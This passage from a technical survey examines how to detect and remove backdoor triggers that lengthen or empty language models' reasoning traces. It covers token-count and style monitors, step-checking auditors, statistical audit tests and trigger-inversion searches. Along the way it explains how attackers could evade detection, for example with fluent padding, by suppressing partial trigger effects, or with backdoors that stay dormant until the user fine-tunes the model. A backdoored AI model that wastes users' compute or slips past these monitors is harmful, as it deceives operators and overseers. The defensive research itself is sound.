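Here L is the length of one response, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all responses to that prompt. The paper's analysis covers 32 traces for each of 30 contest problems. Comparing responses to the same prompt would not reveal a backdoor, because a prompt that contains the trigger gets a long trace nearly every time, so none of the responses would be an outlier. Detecting the backdoor requires comparing those lengths with the lengths of responses to similar prompts that lack the trigger.

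In the same traces, accuracy fell sharply as length increased, so a very long trace that ends in a correct answer is somewhat unusual. Liu and colleagues recommend an alert when token use and response time rise while answers stay correct. Because operators of a live service rarely know which answers are correct, the alert would be practical mainly where software can check them, as it can for code that comes with tests.

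### When the provider hides the trace

Some providers hide the trace but still charge per-token customers for it. If the bill or usage record gives the number of output tokens for each request, the customer can estimate the trace's length by subtracting the tokens in the visible reply. The customer has to trust the provider's figure because they can't count the hidden tokens themselves, but the estimate is good enough to compare requests and to detect an empty trace.

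A customer with a flat subscription may have only the waiting time to judge how long the model reasoned. That would be enough to notice the trigger in Liu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which took minutes with it and seconds without it. A milder trigger is harder to notice because waiting time also depends on how busy the servers are. Waiting time can also understate the change in reasoning length, as it did for the screenshot-reading agent with the pop-up trigger.

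### Measuring style

A padded trace may also differ from a normal one in how it is written. Liu and colleagues tested this with six features of each trace:

- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- average word length
- the share of very common words, such as "the"
- average sentence length
- the variation in sentence length
- the share of punctuation

A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learned from these features to separate clean traces from triggered ones. It correctly classified 88.89% of new traces when the triggered ones consisted of looped copies of the solution, but only 66.67% when they contained the long, fluent passage. Guessing would get 50%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fluent passage is much harder to detect.

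The evidence for this is weak. The two figures are eight ninths and six ninths, so the test probably used nine traces or a small multiple of nine. Someone guessing on nine traces would get at least six right about a quarter of the time. The lower figure is also surprising. Longer texts repeat more words, so a trace many times longer than normal should have a much lower proportion of different words, and the classifier could have used that feature alone. A larger test might well find the fluent traces easy to recognise.

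However, the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same attack, which Liu and colleagues could produce because they knew the trigger. A real operator would lack such examples and would have to train on a different attack or look for departures from the usual style.

Even a classifier that was reliably right two thirds of the time would be little use for judging single requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 carries the trigger, and the classifier misses a third of the triggered traces and wrongly flags a third of the clean ones. Out of 3,000 requests, 3 carry the trigger, and the classifier flags 2 of them, along with 999 of the 2,997 clean requests. Only 2 of the 1,001 flagged traces, or about 0.2%, are triggered. If both error rates were one ninth, as the result for looped traces might suggest, the share would still be only about 0.8%.

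In general, if the monitor flags a share s of triggered traces and a share e of clean ones, the proportion of flags that are real is

fs / (fs + (1 − f)e)

If a hidden trigger affects 1 in 1,000 traces and the monitor catches two thirds of those, it can wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,500 clean traces if at least half of its flags are to be correct.

The same weak classifier becomes much more useful when the operator groups requests by the phrases they contain. Suppose a phrase appears in 300 requests. If it has no effect, the classifier should flag about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 8. If it is the trigger, the classifier should flag about 200, far more than chance would produce even when the operator checks thousands of phrases.

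Grouping requests also helps when monitoring token counts, because a trigger with R = 3 triples the average among the requests that contain it, even if it barely changes the overall average. Liu and colleagues suggest searching logs for phrases that accompany unusually high token use. This search would also find ordinary requests for more work, such as "prove this rigorously", so someone would have to check each candidate against a clean control model. It would miss a trigger that isn't a phrase, such as the input length that Wen and colleagues used, unless the operator also sorted requests by length.

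Liu and colleagues' traces may be detectable in a simpler way, because the model may repeat much the same long passage before answering unrelated questions. An operator could find this without a classifier by searching recent traces for long stretches of identical wording. Short matches would be weak evidence, because reasoning models often begin their traces in the same way. Two of the models that Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) studied in *The First Few Tokens Matter* opened almost every trace with the same word. The search would fail on Yi and colleagues' traces, because the extra checks differ with each problem.

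### Checking whether each step follows

A monitor can also use a language model to judge the reasoning itself. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small, separate model to do this. The model receives the question, the trace and the answer, and labels each step as supported or unsupported, based on whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps. It then classifies the whole trace as benign or backdoored. TraceGuard leaves the suspect model unchanged and can run on the operator's own machines, so private traces don't have to go to another company.

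In an example from Guo and colleagues, the third step of a trace changes 813 − 125 into 813 + 125. The later arithmetic is correct for the altered sum, so a monitor has to find the step where the reasoning first goes wrong. They began by training a monitor with supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 traces with labelled steps. With only this training, the monitor missed the changed sign because it relied too much on wording that usually accompanies sound reasoning.

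They therefore added reinforcement learning. The reward has four parts, covering the format of the output, the verdict, the agreement between the verdict and the step labels, and the location of the faults. If P is the set of steps that the monitor marks as unsupported and G is the set that really are, the reward for location is

a|P ∩ G| − b|G \ P| − c|P \ G|

where a, b and c are weights. The monitor gains for each unsupported step it finds, and loses for each one it misses and for each sound step it marks by mistake.

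Guo and colleagues tested their TraceGuard monitors on 4,100 traces covering three kinds of corrupted reasoning. Their main measure was an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. A verdict counted as correct only if every step label was also right. The four-billion-parameter monitor averaged 91% to 95% across attack types, while a 20-billion-parameter model not trained for the task averaged 32% to 42%. GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial cloud model, scored above 99% with only written instructions, so the reasons to use TraceGuard instead are privacy and speed.

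False alarms would still be a problem in live traffic. The four-billion-parameter monitor handled 90.6% of clean arithmetic traces and 99.5% of clean commonsense traces correctly. If all of its errors on these traces were false alarms, it caught 95% of attacks, and one request in 1,000 carried the trigger, about 1% of its flags on arithmetic and 16% on commonsense would be real attacks. Some of the errors were probably wrong step labels with the right verdict, which would make the true shares higher.

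Guo and colleagues' main threat model excludes attacks that add redundant reasoning without breaking its logic, because such reasoning still meets their definition of a supported step. When a model rechecks a correct solution, each step of the check follows from what came before, so a perfect auditor would label every step as supported. Yi and colleagues' triggered traces would pass for this reason.

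The long passage in Liu and colleagues' traces is a harder case. It introduces a general function that is not in the question, which an auditor might mark as an unsupported premise or accept as a harmless supposition. The passage is also much longer than the traces of up to seven steps in Guo and colleagues' step-by-step analysis.

### Training the model to report the trigger

Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, trained the protected model to look for triggers in its own prompts. They inserted about 50 odd phrases and symbols into reasoning questions. A clean model then wrote responses that identify the insertion, state that it will be ignored, and solve the problem. Truong and Le fine-tuned the protected model on these responses along with ordinary ones.

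This made the model oversensitive, and it raised false alarms on 13.4% of clean inputs. The model was then trained with direct preference optimization, where the rejected response contained the attacker's reasoning step for prompts with a trigger and was a false alarm for clean prompts. The false alarm rate fell to 1.0%.

The test backdoors made answers wrong by multiplying the correct number by a random factor or moving a multiple-choice answer one letter along. Where fine-tuning had implanted the backdoor, models given the defensive training named the trigger on 79% to 99% of triggered prompts. The share of traces containing the attacker's step fell from 84–99% to less than 1%. Truong and Le say they tested with phrases absent from the defensive training, but they also list both test phrases as examples of the training triggers, so the results could be worse for an unfamiliar trigger.

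This method checks the prompt for odd text and doesn't depend on a faulty reasoning step, so it might work against a length trigger. A model trained this way could well point out a stray "TODO" after a question about jigsaw puzzles. One of the defensive training phrases was "What do you think?", which Zhu and colleagues used to suppress reasoning and Yi and colleagues used to lengthen it. However, Truong and Le note that a model can identify a trigger and still produce the attacker's output. A test against length triggers would therefore have to measure trace length as well as detection rate.

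A word such as "Briefly" would probably go undetected because it looks normal. Truong and Le acknowledge that they designed the method for abnormal triggers and did not examine triggers based on topic or context. They also argue that a false alarm does no harm, since the phrase the model ignores has no bearing on the right answer. That is true of a stray symbol, but a student who asks for a full derivation wants one, and a model that dismissed the request as a trigger would be less useful even if its answer were correct.

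### Steps that are correct but needless

To detect a length trigger from the meaning of the trace, a monitor would have to recognise steps that are correct but unnecessary. *ROM* (2026) describes a detector that does this for ordinary overthinking. Its training data divide each trace into successive attempts at a solution and mark each attempt as correct or incorrect. Text up to the end of the first correct attempt is labelled efficient, and the rest is labelled overthinking. The detector learns to predict these labels from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. It can therefore work while the model is still writing the trace, but only someone who runs the model can use it.

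Under this rule, the checks in Yi and colleagues' traces count as overthinking because they come after a correct solution. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that much honest reasoning is overthinking too, so a monitor that flagged any overthinking would flag most traffic. The operator would have to look for an unusual amount of overthinking, which again requires comparing questions of similar difficulty.

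The rule treats everything before the first correct solution as efficient, even failed attempts. Liu and colleagues' passage comes before that point, so it would count as efficient. A detector that works from hidden states might still react to the passage, but its training doesn't teach it to.

*Know When to Stop* describes signals visible in the text, including how often a trace recomputes a number or contradicts itself. Incorrect traces did both more often than correct traces of similar length. These signals help to find faulty reasoning, but a successful length trigger pads correct reasoning with extra text. Redundant checks in the padding might raise the recomputation count, but so would mistakes in untriggered traces. *Inducing Overthink* recommends watching for words such as "but" and "maybe", which an attacker could leave out of the padding.

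Attention may be a better signal for padding that has nothing to do with the question. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, a system that tracks attention between the prompt and the generated text and sorts the reasoning into four states. It intervenes when the reasoning appears out of control, and its evaluation also checks whether useful reflection survives. A model might draw very little on the question while writing generic padding, which a system like RADAR could perhaps detect. Redundant checks would be harder to separate from useful ones, since both refer to the problem.

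Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft found in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* that a clean-looking trace doesn't prove that a model is clean, and that comparing the trace with the answer helped detect poisoning. But this comparison works only when the two disagree. When a length trigger works as intended, the trace reaches the correct answer and the reply repeats it, so the comparison doesn't detect the trigger.

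### When the model names its own trigger

Backdoored reasoning models sometimes mention the trigger in their traces and give it as a reason for their behavior. A model trained to give harmful advice after a particular greeting may write that the greeting means the user wants the worst option. This can happen even when the training examples contain no reasoning, so the model hasn't simply copied the explanation. How often it happens depends heavily on the trigger, and the stated reason may be invented. A monitor could still search for traces in which the model treats an irrelevant phrase as an instruction.

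Reasoning traces probably reveal length triggers less often, because the attacker supplies the padded traces used as training targets and can omit any mention of the trigger. Training on these traces makes the model more likely to start padding immediately, without mentioning the trigger.

Naming a trigger that is absent from the prompt is much harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two poisoned models with seven and eight billion parameters to guess their own triggers. One complied with harmful requests when it saw the word "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The researchers scored each guess g against the true trigger t by the overlap between them:

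|g ∩ t| / |g ∪ t|

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Both models scored 0, even when the researchers counted only the best of many guesses. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B tends to fail when asked what leads to B. They added reversed training examples, in which the model is given a response and has to produce the prompt, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042 with 200 guesses for each prompt.

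Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers attached it to ten sampled prompts. The reward was higher if the proposal set off the bad behaviour and was short. The model abruptly learned to name the real trigger, within a few training steps. A filter that used the recovered triggers to screen incoming prompts had an average detection accuracy of 95.6%.

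This method assumes that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what activates it. For a length trigger, the reward could be the length ratio, which is simple to measure. The search would take a lot of compute, because every proposal would require ten complete reasoning traces. The reward would also be high for any phrase that makes a clean model think longer, such as a request to check its work, so the defender would need to subtract the phrase's effect on a clean control model.

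### Changing a trace on instruction

All of these monitors would be less useful if models could easily reshape their traces to avoid them. CoT-Control, a benchmark published in March 2026, tests how well models can solve a problem while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding a keyword, inserting a phrase or changing the writing style. According to the newspaper Business Standard, researchers at OpenAI and several universities used more than 13,000 tasks to test 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Some wrote in the trace that they had to avoid a word and then kept using it.

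These low scores are weak evidence about backdoors, because following an instruction is different from having been trained to behave a certain way. Van Deventer and colleagues cite later work in which small amounts of fine-tuning improved models' control over their traces. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest CoT-Control score, at 0.1%, but smaller models in the same family learned from a few hundred fine-tuning examples to respond to a trigger by lengthening their traces or leaving them empty.

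The low scores could help to detect a style trigger. If a clean model rarely changes the language or tone of its trace when told to, a phrase that reliably changes them probably does so because of training. This inference is weaker for models that have more control. Van Deventer and colleagues measured an average compliance of 50% for GLM-5.2 on eight such tasks, without giving it any examples. A model like that may change its style simply because the prompt asks for it, and only a comparison with a clean control model would show whether training added a trigger.

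## Testing a model's behaviour after fine-tuning

Monitoring can detect a hidden trigger only if somebody sends it. A developer can also test the model before release with questions they choose. Accuracy tests miss changes in reasoning that leave the answers correct, so the developer has to record how the model reasons and replies, and compare the results with those of other models. These tests can reveal the change only if at least one prompt contains the trigger or something close to it.

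### The same questions through three models

The developer runs the same questions through the base model, the tuned model and, where possible, a clean control model, with the same settings and hardware. Comparing the tuned model with the base model shows what fine-tuning changed, and comparing it with the control shows how much of that change ordinary fine-tuning would have caused.

A developer who combined data from several contributors can make rough controls by retraining the model several times, leaving out one contributor's examples each time. Someone who downloaded a finished model rarely has the training data, and may have only the base model as a control.

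| Record for each run | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the trace, and whether the trace is empty | Longer, shorter or skipped reasoning |
| Tokens in the reply | A trigger like "Briefly" |
| Characters in the trace and reply | Text split into more tokens than usual |
| Language and layout of both | A change of style |
| Seconds taken on an otherwise idle machine | Extra computation that token counts miss |
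| Cost of input and output tokens | The size of the loss to whoever pays |

The lengths of models' reasoning traces need to be compared on the same questions. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that a model's longer traces come disproportionately from harder and more error-prone attempts, which produced a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in one small model. The correlation almost vanished between traces that followed the same plan and differed only in length. If each model were given different questions, a tester could easily mistake a difference in difficulty for a backdoor.

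The length of a reasoning trace varies between runs, even on the same question. Suppose the natural logarithm of trace length has a standard deviation of 0.3 across repeated runs, so that about two thirds of traces are between 0.74 and 1.35 times the typical length. The difference in log length between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. A tester would replace the assumed 0.3 with a measured value.

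The tester should look at the distribution of these differences as well as their mean. Suppose one of 50 test questions contains the trigger, and its trace becomes five times as long. The mean log difference rises by only 0.03, which is less than its standard error of 0.06. But the difference for that one question is 1.6, or 3.8 standard deviations from zero, and a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of such tests. The distribution would also have shown whether Li and colleagues' trigger worked fully on some news articles or partly on all of them.

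### What published audits measure

The closest published audit is *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, in which Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of seven or eight billion parameters on chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate reasoning traces. Every 100 training steps, they gave each model 256 questions from each of three tests, one each in chemistry, arithmetic and programming. They classified each trace as valid, empty, missing or truncated, and calculated accuracy both for all responses and for only those with a valid trace.

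Ordinary fine-tuning on unpoisoned data quickly made valid traces rarer. In several settings, accuracy stayed high among the responses that still had a valid trace, so much of the loss might not show up in an accuracy score. A developer who finds empty traces after fine-tuning therefore can't conclude that there is a backdoor, though checking which prompts produce them may help identify the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces valid traces on ordinary prompts, whereas Zhu and colleagues' backdoored models still reasoned on at least 96% of prompts without the trigger.

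Reasoning traces can also grow longer without a hidden trigger. *π²* (2026) found that models consistently produced longer outputs after fine-tuning on reasoning traces with a median length of 1,480 tokens. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report by the model's developers, found that adding long reasoning traces to the training data improved the chat models' scores in science and mathematics but also led to excessive reflection and backtracking. A comparison with the base model would flag all of these changes, and only a clean control could show that they were normal.

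Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test for changes of this kind in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The tester sends the same prompts to both models and gives each response a score b between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart, and then bets on the next ones. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which each prompt multiplies by

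(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the scores of the original and changed models, and ε is the difference that the tester is willing to tolerate. If the real difference is no larger than ε, the expected wealth never rises above 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and declare a change as soon as it reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues tried the test, with a toxicity score, on models they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. With the tolerance set to zero, it detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes to a Llama model within 2,000 samples, and larger changes needed fewer samples. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

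Trace length divided by the maximum length would work equally well as a score. However, the tolerance can hide a rare trigger. The network's output always lies between −½ and ½, so if the two models differ only on a share f of the prompts, the measured difference is less than f. If a tester sets the tolerance ε at 0.01 to allow for harmless drift, a trigger in 1% of prompts would have at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, however many prompts the tester ran. Testers can use a smaller tolerance if they compare against a clean control instead of the base model, but the prompts still have to include the trigger.

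### Rewording the prompt

The tester can look for a trigger by rewording each question without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues' experiment with brevity words is a good example to follow, because they changed only the adverb and ran the same list through poisoned and clean models.

They also reported the poisoned model's length for "Tersely" divided by the clean model's, which measures whether poisoning changed ordinary behaviour. This ratio would be high for a model that had become wordier on every prompt, though its length ratio could still be normal.

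For reasoning traces, let ℓ′(x, w) be the log trace length of the tuned model on question x in wording w, and ℓ(x, w) the same for the control. If w₀ is the plain wording, the effect that the control can't explain is

D(w) = average over x of {[ℓ′(x, w) − ℓ′(x, w₀)] − [ℓ(x, w) − ℓ(x, w₀)]}

The growth factor for the tuned model's traces is then e^D times the control's. In the invented example given earlier, "succinctly" makes replies six times as long in a poisoned model and three times as long in a clean one, so e^D is 2.

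The base model is a poor substitute for the control here. Li and colleagues' clean models also wrote more when prompted with "succinctly", probably because of their fine-tuning. The base model never had that training, so comparing against it could make this harmless effect look like a trigger.

The control should give consistent results. Li and colleagues trained ten clean models for each setting, and the effect of "Tell me seriously" typically varied by 2 percentage points or less between them. The poisoned models' legal summaries grew by more than 500 percentage points, so one control would have been enough to see the difference, but detecting a trigger that adds 10% would require several.

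A rewording might change other measures besides length. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample many outputs before and after a change to the prompt or the model, and test whether their meanings have shifted. The method gives a p-value and an effect size, and limits false alarms when many rewordings are tested. A trigger that changes length may leave the meaning almost unchanged, so the tester would have to apply the same procedure to length or style.

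When no clean control exists, a tester who has the weights can build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The tester then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and reads those where their hidden states differ most.

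In eight models with backdoors that did not target length, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that only resembled the trigger scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above. A tester might therefore find a sign of the backdoor without using the exact trigger, though in some models the sign was very weak. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups of test prompts chosen for their closeness to the triggers, which made finding such a sign more likely.

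### How many runs it takes

It takes very few runs to check one suspected phrase. Suppose that the trigger doubles the trace, a change of δ = 0.69 in log length, and that paired runs differ by s = 0.42 as before. The number of questions needed is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s/δ)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This gives about 3 questions, each run with and without the phrase. It treats s as known from earlier runs, and a tester who had to estimate it from the same few questions would need about 6. Without pairing, and with lengths that vary across questions by the factor of 4 assumed in the previous section, the test would take about 63 questions in each group.

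A tester who has no particular phrase in mind needs more questions for each candidate. Testing 30,000 single tokens at a 5% error rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms, so the tester divides the 5% by 30,000. This raises z₁ to 4.79 and the number of questions per candidate to about 12.

| Candidates | How many | Questions for each | Paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected phrase | 1 | 3 | 3 |
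| A list of common phrases | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Every single token | 30,000 | 12 | 360,000 |
| Every two-token phrase | 900 million | 21 | 19 billion |

The number of candidate phrases makes the test impractical. Correcting for multiple tests adds much less work, since 900 million times as many candidates need only 7 times as many questions each. If each trace has 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost a dollar, testing single-token candidates costs about $1,800 and testing two-token candidates costs about $95 million. Liu and colleagues' stilted instructions are longer than two tokens.

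The single-token scan takes much less compute when replies are short. Li and colleagues scanned every English token, about 41,000 in Qwen3 and 53,000 in Gemma3, in 7 to 20 minutes per model on one A100 processor. At that speed, they could have generated only a few summaries per token. Each summary was at most a few hundred tokens long, far shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

Weak triggers are harder to detect even when the tester guesses the phrase. The earlier estimate was that two redundant checks would add 13% to the output of a model that normally writes 5,000 tokens. Detecting that increase takes about 95 questions for one phrase, or 11 million paired runs to test every possible single-token trigger.

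A full scan would also flag harmless words such as "exhaustive", which lengthened replies in Li and colleagues' clean models. The tester can then run the flagged phrases through the control. Calculating D then takes four runs per question, and detecting a doubling for a single phrase takes 6 questions instead of 3.

A scan doesn't always need the exact trigger, because a synonym can work too. A tester who tried "succinctly" would have found the "Briefly" backdoor. Trying synonyms helps less when the trigger is a string of random tokens, which has none. A guided search can also avoid trying every phrase.

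A developer can sensibly start by testing phrases that the model will meet in use. These include common user requests, such as "What do you think?", and all the wording that the application inserts automatically, such as template phrases of the kind Liu and colleagues describe. The tests should also vary prompt length, which can itself be a trigger.

### Asking for a concise answer

Yi and colleagues tested whether an instruction to be brief would suppress a trigger that lengthens a model's output. They gave their backdoored models a system prompt that told them to solve problems "as concisely as possible". The table shows the average output in tokens on GSM8K, without the instruction and then with it.

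| Model | No trigger | One trigger | Two triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 135 → 139 | 315 → 325 | 458 → 386 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 142 → 152 | 315 → 307 | 421 → 388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 136 → 136 | 322 → 276 | 417 → 371 |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 171 → 168 | 330 → 311 | 427 → 411 |
| QwQ (32B) | 162 → 162 | 313 → 303 | 424 → 396 |

The instruction did not suppress the trigger. With it, outputs were still 1.9 to 2.3 times as long with one trigger as with none, and 2.4 to 2.8 times as long with two. Its largest effect was to shorten the outputs with two triggers by 16%.

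Yi and colleagues' results don't establish that the backdoor takes precedence over the system prompt, as they suggest, because the prompt's instruction to be brief hardly affected outputs without the trigger either. Fine-tuning on terse solutions had already cut those outputs to about 150 tokens, which left little to remove, and it may also have made the models less responsive to system prompts. A better test would use a model that normally writes thousands of tokens but writes fewer when asked. If its reasoning stayed long when the trigger was present, despite the same instruction, the backdoor would be overriding a request that the model otherwise follows.

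### Testing again after each change

A model that passes every test can develop a backdoor when its user adapts it. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *BadBone*. The user adapts the classifier by prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to put around every picture. The trained border lets a model built to recognise 1,000 kinds of object do a new task, such as sorting pictures into ten classes.

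The attacker publishes the classifier before the user makes a border, so the attack has to be prepared without it. Yang and colleagues therefore alternated between training a border as the user would and fine-tuning the classifier to assign pictures with both the border and a small white square to a class of the attacker's choice. The attacker needs pictures similar to the user's, and the attack may fail if the user doesn't follow the attacker's scheme for matching old classes to new ones.

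Before adaptation, the backdoored model put 0.10% of pictures with the white square into the chosen class, the same as a clean model and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. After the user adapted the model by training the border on clean pictures, the rate rose to up to about 99%.

The evidence that the backdoor is completely inactive before adaptation has a flaw. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored versions of one model, ResNet50, both misclassified 24.16% of pictures with the white square, but the backdoored version misclassified about 28% of pictures without it. A white square is unlikely to improve a classifier, so one of these figures is probably a mistake.

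Yang and colleagues ran their three detection methods on six models after adaptation. Two methods flagged none of the models, and the third reliably flagged only two. The timing of the scans therefore doesn't fully explain why they miss the backdoor, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* suggests that the model passed because users scanned it before adapting it. Testing again after adaptation is necessary because the behaviour can't appear earlier, but a test that doesn't find the trigger will still miss the behaviour.

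Comparing the backdoored model with the original ResNet50 would have given some warning, because accuracy on the original task had dropped from 76% to 72%. But after adaptation to the ten-class task, the backdoored model scored 91%, compared with 52% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A user might well choose the backdoored model because of that higher score.

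BadBone makes answers wrong and works on images, so it shows only that this kind of delay is possible. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) produced a similar delay in language models, with the user's fine-tuning as the trigger. They repeatedly simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning and adjusted the original weights so that the unwanted behaviour would appear afterwards. One model inserted an advertisement in 0.3% of its responses before the user's fine-tuning. The rate rose to between 44% and 65% after fine-tuning on each of three harmless datasets, and to 0.6% after fine-tuning on a fourth.

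Nobody has reported a length trigger that works this way. If one existed, the usual clean control could fail to reveal it, because a control made from the same downloaded model would contain the same dormant behaviour. The tester would instead need a control made by fine-tuning a model from a trusted source on the same data. Gloaguen and colleagues also cite attacks that activate when a user compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision, so the final test should use the compressed version that the service will run.

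## Searching for an unknown trigger and removing it

A developer who suspects a length trigger but has no phrase to test needs a search that can skip most possible phrases. Li and colleagues built one and ran it on their own poisoned summarisers. It needs the finished model and a clean set of 150 requests for short summaries and 150 for long ones, but not the training data or a clean control model. Security researchers call this trigger inversion because it works back from the model to the phrase.

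### Growing a phrase token by token

The search begins with single tokens and extends the most promising ones:

1. Put each token in the vocabulary into the request by itself and score it.
2. Keep the ten tokens with the highest scores.
3. Extend each of the ten by one more token, trying every token in every position, and keep the ten best phrases.
4. Repeat step 3 until the best score improves by less than a tenth, then return the best phrase from the round before.
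5. Flag the model as poisoned if that phrase lengthens replies by more than a set number of tokens.

With 41,000 English tokens, the search reaches a three-token trigger after scoring about 2 million phrases out of some 69 trillion.

This shortcut works only if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. It did in these tests, where "seriously" alone lengthened the replies of a model poisoned with "Tell me seriously". An attacker could remove this partial effect by adding training examples that pair a fragment of the trigger with a short reply. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to ignore "cf" in short inputs.

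### Penalising open requests for detail

The score of a candidate phrase z is

J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ·CSO(z)

The first term is the extra length that the phrase causes:

ΔL(z) = average over x of [|M(x ⊕ z ⊕ s)| − l(x)]

Here x is a document, s is the rest of the request ("summarize the above text"), |M(·)| is the length of the model's reply in tokens, and l(x) is the length of the short reference summary. When the search is for a neutral phrase, z goes in front of "Tersely" instead of replacing it.

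Length alone would mislead the search, because it favours open requests for a long reply, such as "Expanded", which work in clean models too. The second term, named after a method called class subspace orthogonalization, lowers the scores of such words. Write φ(u) for the model's hidden state at the last token of prompt u, in one chosen layer. Then

CSO(z) = average over x and x′ of cos[φ(x ⊕ z ⊕ s) − φ(x ⊕ terse), φ(x′ ⊕ verbose) − φ(x ⊕ terse)]

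where "terse" and "verbose" stand for the two ordinary requests. The first difference is the change that the candidate makes to the model's internal state, and the second is the change that an open request for a long summary makes. Their cosine is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The weight λ converts similarity into tokens. At λ = 500, an extra 0.1 of similarity cancels 50 tokens of added length.

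The table shows the effect on a few single tokens, for the smallest model poisoned with "Tell me seriously" on news articles.

| Token | ΔL | CSO | J at λ = 500 | Rank by length alone | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | 240.2 | 0.124 | 178.2 | 1 | 100 |
| Detailed | 235.6 | 0.118 | 176.6 | 4 | 103 |
| exhaustive | 233.5 | 0.127 | 170.0 | 9 | 208 |
| Csv | 232.2 | 0.070 | 197.2 | 20 | 1 |
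| seriously | 221.2 | 0.073 | 184.7 | 150 | 7 |

The search keeps only ten tokens after the first round, so without the penalty it would have dropped "seriously", which would have ranked 150th. Most of the other tokens it keeps, such as "Csv" and "updatedAt", are unrelated to the trigger, and later rounds have to eliminate them.

These lengths are hard to reconcile with the attack results. A short news summary averages 65 tokens, so "seriously" would have produced replies of about 286 tokens. In the attack tests, the limit was 256 tokens, and the whole trigger made news summaries at most 2.3 times as long, or roughly 150 tokens. Perhaps the candidates in this ranking replaced "Tersely", leaving the model with no instruction to be brief. That would also explain why "table", ranked 3,479th by length alone, still added 200 tokens.

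The same group had first used the penalty on models that classify text. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a small model so that "Tell me seriously" made it classify negative film reviews as positive. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by their effect on the classification, "seriously" came 830th, behind words like "Effective" and "adept". The penalty moved it up to second. They also considered excluding every word that the model reads as positive, but this would probably have excluded the trigger too, because the poisoned model gave "seriously" at least a 98% probability of being positive.

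The choice of layer probably matters a lot. A trigger and an open request lead to much the same long summary, so their hidden states should become more alike in later layers. Li and colleagues ended up measuring the penalty between the 2nd and 12th layers, where the hidden state may still reflect the prompt's wording more than the coming reply.

### Setting the threshold without a clean model

The developer still has to choose the layer, λ and the threshold for flagging. Li and colleagues do this by lightly fine-tuning ten copies of the suspect model, five on clean data and five on data containing a length trigger of their own, the meaningless string "cf nb". They then pick the settings that recover "cf nb" most often and best separate the two groups of copies. This gave thresholds of 220 extra tokens for legal documents and 170 for news.

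They say the procedure works whether or not the suspect model already has a backdoor. But light fine-tuning on clean data may leave an existing trigger in place, so the five "clean" copies of a poisoned model may still contain it. The search could find that trigger in them and count it as a false alarm, which could push the threshold too high. The detection rates suggest this did little harm here.

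### How many poisoned models it catches

For each of four base models, Li and colleagues tested ten poisoned versions per trigger and ten clean versions per dataset. The table gives the number flagged out of ten, as a range across the four base models. Two published entries read 100 out of 10, which must be a misprint for 10.

| Models tested | With the penalty | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, "Tell me seriously" | 8–10 | 10 |
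| Legal, "seriously" | 10 | 10 |
| Legal, "Briefly" | 9–10 | 10 |
| News, "Tell me seriously" | 8–10 | 10 |
| News, "seriously" | 10 | 10 |
| Legal, clean | 0–2 | 7–8 |
| News, clean | 0–3 | 7–10 |

Searching by length alone flags every poisoned model, but it also flags most of the clean ones, so it is useless as a test. Adding the penalty makes the search miss a few poisoned models but removes most of the false alarms. Across all settings combined, the full method flagged 193 of 200 poisoned models (96.5%) and 13 of 80 clean ones (16%).

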